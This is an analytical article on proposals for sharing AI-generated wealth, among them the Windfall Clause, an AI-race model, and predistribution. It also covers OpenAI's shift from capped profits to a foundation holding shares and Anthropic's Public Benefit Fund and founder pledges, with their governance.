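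### Ways out of the promise

The simplest way for a company to avoid paying would be to book its profit elsewhere, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the worldwide profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries together. The company also could not empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it can lawfully pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, including what it owes under the clause.

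It could also sell the AI system to a company that had not signed the clause. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would keep only about $670 billion of a $2 trillion sale. They should therefore refuse any price below $3 trillion, and at that price the charity loses nothing.

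The reasoning works if the buyer is unrelated to the seller. If the same people own both companies, they may accept a very low price, since they gain as buyers what they lose as sellers. They could also transfer the technology before anyone can prove what it will be worth. The report would rely partly on the duty in American law to perform contracts in good faith. John Bridge, in *England & Wales & Windfalls*, warns that English judges read such duties narrowly. He recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the top and explicitly banning manoeuvres such as transferring the technology without notice.

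Bridge is more worried about what happens after a plain breach. He thinks the usual way of calculating damages would probably not compensate the charity, and that in many situations a court could not order the company to keep its promise. If a judge measured the charity's loss by the promise's value at signing, the company could break the promise, pay a trivial sum and keep the windfall.

Bridge also finds a conflict between UK competition law and one of the main reasons for signing, which is to earn goodwill. If many AI companies publicised their signatures and urged rivals to join, the UK competition authority might treat this as an unlawful arrangement between competitors and declare the agreements void. Bridge admits that this reading is a stretch, but he still advises companies not to advertise that they have signed, which would lose them much of the goodwill.

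Both sides can agree to change even a well-drafted contract. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had a term that would have cut off Microsoft's access to new technology if OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI as capable as people. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that the companies removed this term in April 2026. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues cited as a precedent for the Windfall Clause, no longer exists either. A company would need the distributor's consent to change a Windfall Clause, so it matters a great deal who appoints the distributor. One safeguard in the report by O'Keefe and colleagues is to give an outside party the right to sue the distributor's managers if they neglect its purpose.

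The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any drafting would be good enough. In *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, a critique written in 2020 and published two years later, he imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profit, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause. The people drafting it today might have $10 million, a millionth as much. He compared this with the case in which US states won $206 billion from tobacco companies. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so at a ratio of a million to one, the companies would have had about $8,000 for their defence.

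Leike said his figures were made up, and they are too high for the illustrative schedule. A company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. A reader of the critique replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a company has hired a few excellent lawyers, the result depends on the judge and the evidence. That is probably true of an honest court, but a company could spend the money in other ways.

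O'Keefe and colleagues list bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers among the dangers. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. The last suggestion is clever, but the company would have to give an opponent access to its best system just when it was deciding whether to obey the law.

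### A race in which companies pledge the prize

The clause might also make AI development safer, because winning the AI race would matter less. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding the clause to a mathematical model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

In the original race, each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds a rival's victory.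 At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, its rival can expect a payoff of 0.2 (half of 0.4) from staying behind. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the rival could expect 0.25 from staying behind and 0.3 from overtaking, so it would cut its safety to win. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

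The clause adds the pledged share, which is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, which is how much the companies dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes. At an enmity of 0, they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

If the companies in the example pledge half the prize and the donation enmity is 0.2, a successful winner gets 0.9 and the loser gets 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, so the rival is less tempted to overtake. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.72, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. Both companies can expect to do better than before, even though the winner gives away half its prize. A pledge of about 65% would remove the danger.

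Bova and colleagues then ask when companies would join. In their central example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 must decide whether to join before either knows who will lead. If they pledge everything, neither gains by beating the other and both can be completely safe. They prefer this to having no clause if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Adding competitors or raising enmity makes the race more dangerous, so companies will accept causes they like even less.

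The paper also concludes that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning their positions, because the leader in a close race needs the clause to keep its rival from cutting corners on safety. But a leader far enough ahead doesn't need it. In the central example, a company with a lead of 0.5 or more can be completely safe and still win, so the pledge only costs it money. Under the paper's assumptions about how capabilities vary, the leader would be that far ahead about 56% of the time. If donation enmity were 0.4, the leader would be better off without a full pledge about 72% of the time. In the model, a signatory therefore has good reason to keep its promise in a close race, but much less reason when it is far ahead, which is the case the clause was written for.

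The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that the winner always pays, that a disaster harms all companies equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The pledges are also far larger than those in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. If the two companies in the example pledged 10%, about the share that a company with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe under that schedule, safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44.

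The model also assumes that the winner and loser have the same opinion of the donations. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that they would disagree, because in practice the winning company's managers would choose the causes. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company can normally spend 10% of its profits. If the company has to donate half its profits, the executive's share falls to 5%, but the executive may direct the donated half to favourite political and charitable projects. Some executives would prefer this, and a rival with opposite politics would be more desperate to stop them.

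O'Keefe and colleagues do not intend managers to have this power. Their sketches include a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund whose experts could not approve grants that mainly helped their own countries. In reply to a similar point, Larks observed that no company had set up such a trust, and that a company's managers would probably have a large say in designing one. Naming the beneficiaries in the contract would answer much of the objection, but it would give up some of the flexibility that makes a private fund attractive.

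### Spreading ownership beforehand

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic and co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that the clause might take effect too late. By then, the owners of AI might be too powerful for anyone to make them pay, and citizens whose labour nobody needed would have little to bargain with. Even if the money came, people would depend on payments from an economy they had no part in running.

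Advocates of predistribution prefer to spread skills and productive property before the wealth concentrates. Their suggestions include training, cheap access to AI, a guaranteed allocation of computing power, and public funds that own shares in AI companies. Their model is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans that helped them earn and own more for the rest of their lives.

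In an earlier essay, *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company grow large enough to owe much. The Bell telephone system's revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output, and the US government broke it up. A company in the third bracket would earn more than twice that share in profit alone. If its profits reached 10% of world output, it would donate about 18% of them. The essay mistakenly puts this at about 1.81% of profits, which is actually the donation as a share of world output.

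O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident that the state would step in. US competition law allows a company to be huge and charge monopoly prices if it became a monopoly by fair means. They also consider a fund that would buy shares in AI companies early and give everyone a vote and a dividend. One advantage they see is that the fund would share control as well as money, which the clause does not. But meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, boards often block buyers who reach 10% or 15%, and a government that took the shares might have to compensate the owners.

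The GI Bill worked because employers wanted educated veterans, but training people to use AI may be worth little if AI later does the whole job. Huang and Manning respond that people who no longer work could still own part of the AI. Shares are therefore the more durable form of predistribution in the extreme case where people no longer work, while skills are more useful if AI leaves people plenty to do.

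The two approaches are compatible. Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may be necessary, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that a fund with shares for everyone might be a good way to distribute a windfall. A company could also hand over shares on the day it signed the clause. The public would then own something the company could not easily take back, whether or not a windfall ever came. But existing shareholders would bear the cost immediately, and the clause was supposed to persuade them because they would pay only if a windfall came.

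## OpenAI: from capped profits to a foundation holding shares

In 2019 OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and assigned everything above the limit to its parent charity, much like a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%. In October 2025 it dropped the limit and gave the charity shares in the company. On paper, the shares made the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the richest in the United States. But it would probably receive far more under the old terms if OpenAI became as profitable as its founders hoped.

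### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it described its goal as advancing AI for humanity's benefit, without needing to earn a financial return. According to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, it also told the tax authority that it had no plans to develop commercial products or form joint ventures with businesses, and intended to make its research freely available.

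Three years later it set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it would have to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. It wanted to raise that money from investors without owing them everything the company might earn. It knew of no legal structure that allowed this, so it invented the "capped-profit" company.

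Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and the charity owned anything the company earned beyond those limits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors because they would be taking less risk. It also expected, if it succeeded, to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees.

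The charity's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts. The papers investors signed began with a prominent warning that the mission came before their returns. However, OpenAI also said in the announcement that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

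Most of the staff moved to the company. The charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*.

The multiples did come down, but the caps became weaker because they could grow over time. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which GeekWire reported when it came out in court, the company's president projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. California Insider reports that this target was to rise with inflation, plus another 20% a year from 2025, until Microsoft had received the full amount.

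At 20% a year, $92 billion becomes $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten, even without inflation. If OpenAI took a long time to make a profit, the claim to be paid before the charity received anything would keep growing. The public had little chance to object. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online guide to the terms, noted that the press had reported the annual increase in 2023 but OpenAI had not acknowledged it.

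### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI's original plan for replacing the caps would also have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two officials with prompting OpenAI to keep the charity in control.

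OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, when its for-profit business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. All now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion.

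The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It gets these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. OpenAI has described this as "significant additional equity" but has not published the formula.

OpenAI's main argument for the change was that it needed capital. In a May 2025 letter, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that serving users and training models would require hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. He also argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Competition may well limit OpenAI's profits, but that doesn't explain why the caps had to go, because they would cost investors money only if OpenAI became extremely profitable.

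Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that it now had a direct path to major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Under the caps, the charity might have had to wait until OpenAI had paid its investors in full, but now it can try to sell shares.

### Which bargain pays more

To compare the two bargains, suppose that the company is worth *V* in total and that investors and employees could claim at most *C* under the caps. The charity was last in line, so it would have received *V* − *C* if the company was worth more than *C*, and nothing otherwise. It now has 0.26*V* whatever happens. The old terms pay more when

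*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or 0.74*V* > *C*, or *V* > 1.35*C* (approximately).

The value of *C* is not public. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate of about $272 billion by the financial columnist Matt Levine. With that figure, the two bargains are equal when the company is worth about $368 billion. The comparison below leaves out the warrant and assumes that the Foundation keeps its full 26%, though new shares may dilute that stake.

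| Value of the company | Charity's share under the caps | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $580 billion | $222 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion when it made the exchange and at $852 billion by May 2026. At the $500 billion valuation, Levine's estimate implies that the charity gave up a claim worth $228 billion for shares worth $130 billion. But Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low even when Levine made it, and later investors would have added to the total. If *C* were $600 billion, the old terms would pay the charity more than its shares only if OpenAI were worth more than about $811 billion. At $500 billion, the charity would appear to have exchanged a worthless claim for shares worth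 $130 billion.

Even then, the old claim would have been worth something, because OpenAI's future value is uncertain. Suppose investors value it at $500 billion because it has an even chance of becoming worth $1 trillion or nothing. With *C* at $600 billion, the charity would have had an even chance of receiving $400 billion or nothing, which is worth $200 billion on average and still more than $130 billion. The charity could never receive less than zero, and it kept every dollar above the caps, so it benefited from uncertainty in a way ordinary shareholders do not.

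This made the old claim very hard to price. When OpenAI was worth $157 billion, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not tell whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Anyone who takes over a charity's assets for private gain is legally required to pay full market value for them. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to study the deal, and OpenAI's board had its own financial advisers.

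Mowshowitz estimates that the charity lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. The higher figure depends on very optimistic assumptions about OpenAI's future, but the charity does seem to have lost value. The warrant does little to change this. A tenfold rise from $500 billion would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Based on Levine's estimate, the warrant would then have to give the Foundation another $3.4 trillion, more than two-thirds of the company, to match the old terms.

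A smaller share could still be worth more if removing the caps made the company much more valuable. With *C* at $272 billion, the Foundation would break even if the change raised OpenAI's value from $500 billion to about $877 billion. Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (September 2025) said the change would let the company raise the capital its mission required. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the old investors' caps. He also doubts that old investors would have asked for their money back, since the company's value had risen from less than $200 billion when they invested to $500 billion. OpenAI's later rise to $852 billion doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows how much of it would have happened under the caps.

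The Foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse off if it earns a windfall. This may be a sensible trade for a charity that wants to fund medical research this decade. But it is a much weaker way to share the gains from an economically transformative AI system than the 2019 promise was.

### Who controls the company

The Foundation controls the company through a special type of share, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. While it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. It could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for grants without losing its power over the board.

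The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the Foundation's written consent before it changes its mission, sells its main assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, creates new shares that carry a vote on directors. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

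Both states also wanted safety decisions kept separate from profit. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as prices and expansion, they may weigh returns to shareholders as usual. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

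The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, or to weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. But the notice requirement doesn't give California a veto, and the Foundation's directors can choose to give up the Class N shares, so the arrangement depends heavily on who those directors are.

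When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation had nine directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements with the states required one of those eight to leave the company's board within a year. The rest could still serve on both, with annual training on how their duties differ. If the company's board made a decision that harmed the mission, mostly the same people would have to overrule it as the Foundation's directors.

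Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim is slightly too strong, since the charity's board dismissed Altman in 2023. But he returned within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

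Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined it. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Still, although the charity had full legal control of the company, the company's chief executive and its largest investor had both taken part in discussions about who would sit on the charity's board.

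The new rules are more detailed than the old ones and give state officials specific promises to enforce. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the financial terms theft, thinks the control provisions are about as good as one could hope for, if the directors use them. Stopping a profitable release would be a good test of whether they do. It would also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares, which make up nearly all its wealth.

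### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, went to court to reverse its move towards profit. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk sought between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). By the time of the trial, he wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to leave the board.

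OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. Its lawyers said his donations came with no conditions, and that he was suing because he had failed to gain control of OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI.

Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune noted that the jurors ruled only on the three-year time limit, not on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

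The result removed a serious threat to the new structure, but it provides little evidence about whether the exchange was fair. The two attorneys general were better placed to challenge its fairness, and they had agreed not to object. Bonta's agreement depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office, including its claim that the terms were financially fair to the charity.

### What the Foundation has paid out

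In 2024, the last year before the change, the charity received $4,433 in donations and gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The charity began 2025 with about $14 million.

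By the end of 2025, the Foundation had $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times on a tax filing, divides this into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little harsh, since the Foundation had held the shares for only two months by then.

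Nearly all of that money went to 208 community organisations across the United States, which could spend it as they wished. The grants were part of the $50 million People-First AI Fund, which had attracted almost 3,000 applications. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced the remaining $9.5 million and promised another $50 million for 2026. One recipient, Dollar For, helps low-income patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven. Another, Every Cure, uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases, in the hope of finding new uses for the drugs.

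The Foundation has much larger plans. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. It gave no deadline. In March 2026 it said that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including the early part of the $25 billion. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, described four areas of work:

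- Life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease, public health data, and deadly diseases that receive too little funding.
- AI resilience, which covers children's safety, preparation for disease outbreaks, and independent testing of AI models.
- Jobs and the economy, where the Foundation was still consulting unions, economists and small businesses.
- Community programmes, including the People-First AI Fund.

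By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing. It has approved as much as it promised, ahead of schedule, but has yet to pay out much of the money. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of its holdings at the end of 2025. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to distribute the $25 billion.

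### Why it can pay slowly

US tax law requires a private foundation, typically one funded by a single donor, to spend roughly 5% of its investment assets on charity each year. For $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so this minimum doesn't apply. Its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose and may not let insiders profit improperly, but they have wide freedom over when to spend.

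The Foundation also has practical reasons to start slowly. Nearly all its wealth is in shares of OpenAI, which lost $39 billion in 2025 and cannot afford to pay dividends. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing, so the Foundation would have to sell to private buyers. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* suggests that plenty of funds and wealthy families want to buy into large private companies. A sale of $8.4 billion would be only 5% of the Foundation's holdings, so a shortage of buyers probably explains only part of the Foundation's slow start.

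A shortage of staff may explain more. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the charity before March 2026. That month, Taylor announced the heads of several programmes and a finance chief, and said the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, previously oversaw more than $500 million in grants at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Spending $25 billion over ten years would mean giving away $2.5 billion a year, five times that amount. Taylor presents 2026 as a year for building a team and learning what works, and a new foundation that tried to spend billions at once would probably waste a lot of money.

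Waiting also has drawbacks, especially for the resilience programme. If the shares keep rising, the Foundation will have more to give in 2035, but money to prepare for an AI-enabled disease outbreak is much less useful after the outbreak. Waiting also leaves the Foundation exposed to a fall in OpenAI's share price, perhaps just when AI is causing the problems the Foundation hopes to address.

Critics also question whose interests the spending will serve. Weissman has compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that works for its company's benefit. Grants that help charities adopt AI may also bring customers to OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, runs the programme that funds independent tests of AI models. This does not make the grants bad, but a tester who finds serious faults in OpenAI's products would be criticising the source of the Foundation's money.

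Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that whether the product OpenAI is developing serves humanity as its founders intended is as important as the grants. OpenAI has long argued that it does, partly because people can use many of its products for free. If OpenAI is right, most of the benefit reaches the public through the business, and the grants are a small addition. But free products also attract paying customers, so the business might have offered them even without a charity in control.

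## Anthropic: a company fund and its founders' pledges

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company, and no charity controls it. It plans to share its wealth by giving away some of its shares. When it went public in November 2026, it had a fund for this purpose and a scheme that adds company shares to those its employees donate, and its seven founders had pledged to donate 80% of their holdings.

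KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and that the founders sold more than 23 million of their own. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that people can still claim through options and similar rights. Anthropic says that the fund, the matching scheme and the pledges together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, but some of these promises would be much easier to break than others.

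### How firmly each promise binds

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. In the listing prospectus it filed eight days later, the company reported that it had contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund, or 5% of the fully diluted total at the end of June. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form, and Anthropic owns all of it.

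Anthropic has set the shares aside but has not yet parted with them. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes both documents, explains that the shares legally exist but that Anthropic's accounts leave them out while its subsidiary holds them. Other shareholders give up nothing until the fund donates or sells some. The prospectus allows the fund to do either, and Anthropic has not yet published rules on how the fund must use the proceeds of a sale.

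The employee scheme has a longer record. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. If an early employee gives 1,000 shares, the company adds 3,000, and the combined 4,000 are worth $332,000 at the listing price. TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That is 2.3 company shares for each pledged share, so nearly two-thirds of the pledged stock must be on the three-for-one terms.

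Anthropic has already recorded $541 million of matching expenses for 2025, about 4% of its operating costs that year. Employees cannot take back shares they have given to a charity or a donor-advised fund.

The founders' pledge is the largest promise and the easiest to break. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, 80% of which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report, adds that they may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other charitable vehicles. A founder could therefore keep the pledge by moving shares into a foundation he or she runs, and the money might not reach a hospital or a school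 for years.

### How the fund could grow

Anthropic's board may issue the Public Benefit Fund more shares, equal to up to 2% of the company, each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the $83 listing price. The next milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280.

The shares must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new issue must also be above it. On 23 November the shares closed at $87.64. They would have to rise another 42%, and mostly stay there for more than four months, before the board could add shares. If the price later collapsed, the fund would keep the extra shares.

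The table shows how the rule works from a starting total of about 18 billion shares if the board grants the full 2% every time, Anthropic issues no other shares, and the fund gives nothing away.

| Share price | Value of the company | Fund's stake | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $2.3 trillion | 6.6% | $150 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.5 trillion | 8.4% | $294 billion |
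| $280.13 | $5.4 trillion | 10.2% | $546 billion |

The fund's stake starts below 5% because Anthropic had more shares by November than in June. It then grows by slightly less than two percentage points at each step because the new shares also increase the total number of shares. At a share price of $124.50, the board would create 360 million shares worth about $45 billion, and the fund's existing shares would have gained $35 billion in value.

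The grants would cost other shareholders little compared with what they had gained. An investor who owned 1% of the company before the first milestone would own about 0.98% afterwards, but the share price would have risen by 50%. That makes the grants fairly easy to defend, which is a reason to think the board would make them.

The variant of the Windfall Clause that pays in new shares would bind a company by contract, whereas Anthropic's board can decline at every step. But Anthropic's fund can grow long before the tenfold price rise that the OpenAI Foundation's warrant requires. A rise that large would take Anthropic past five milestones, and its fund could then own nearly 14% of the company, about half of the 26% that the OpenAI Foundation started with.

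### Who decides what the fund does

Anthropic's board decides where the fund's money goes until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic has promised to describe that structure in the coming months. At OpenAI, by contrast, the charity appoints the company's directors.

The choice of directors therefore matters, and Anthropic's process is unusual. Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic七名創始人身家均超130亿美元* (2026), a Singaporean report on the prospectus, says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and they largely choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central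 bank, has also joined.

When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders, although AI could greatly help or harm people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. It wanted most directors to answer to the Trust as well. It expected the trustees to focus on the possibility of extreme events, such as a future model causing a catastrophe, and to stay out of everyday business.

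Anthropic has announced no role for the trustees in choosing grants. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust acts only by choosing directors, so it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If the board left the fund idle or spent it badly, the trustees could replace the four directors they elect. That seems drastic for a disagreement about grants, so they would probably do it only in an extreme case.

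The founders also have a good deal of power. Through Founder LLC, they hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has an equal say in how to cast those votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the votes also count when electing the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the board's nominations and governance committee. Stock exchange rules normally require such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board.

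Giving away shares would barely affect this power. To stay in Founder LLC, a founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing. A founder who honoured the 80% pledge would still have ten times that many. The special votes lapse only when fewer than three founders qualify.

Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees voted with them. Anthropic described such a power in 2023, when it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without its trustees' consent. It called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to fix mistakes. The provision is sensible for an untested structure, but it may also let the people with the most to gain from weakening the Trust do so.

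It is unclear whether Anthropic's stockholders approved the fund. In its October announcement, Anthropic described the 5% commitment as "subject to stockholder approval". Its prospectus eight days later reported the shares as already contributed and didn't mention a vote. Token Runner could not confirm whether one had taken place. The most likely explanation is that the stockholders approved the commitment in writing, which those of a private company can do within days. Their approval matters because a vote that bound the company to the commitment would make the fund more secure than a decision by the board alone.

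### What outsiders can check

A private foundation set up by a wealthy American family must file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. The return lists the foundation's assets, its investments, its directors' pay, and the recipient and amount of every grant. The 5% payout rule also applies, and a state attorney general can take the foundation to court if it misuses its money.

None of these rules applies to a company's LLC. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish its accounts every quarter, so large donations should show up as an expense, but it doesn't have to list the recipients. The payout rule would require a fund worth $70 billion to spend about $3.5 billion a year, but because the rule doesn't apply, Anthropic can spend nothing for as long as it likes.

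People outside the company also can do little to enforce its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh that purpose, and in a listed company they generally need at least $2 million in shares. The fund's intended recipients have no such right. By contrast, two attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation, and its tax filings are public.

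Anthropic says it chose an LLC for "adjustability between different forms of giving". This is an advantage because a charity has to show that each payment serves a charitable purpose, which can make it awkward to invest in a business or send money to people who aren't poor. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes Anthropic as considering large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". These distributions might mean cash for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which an LLC could start paying quickly.

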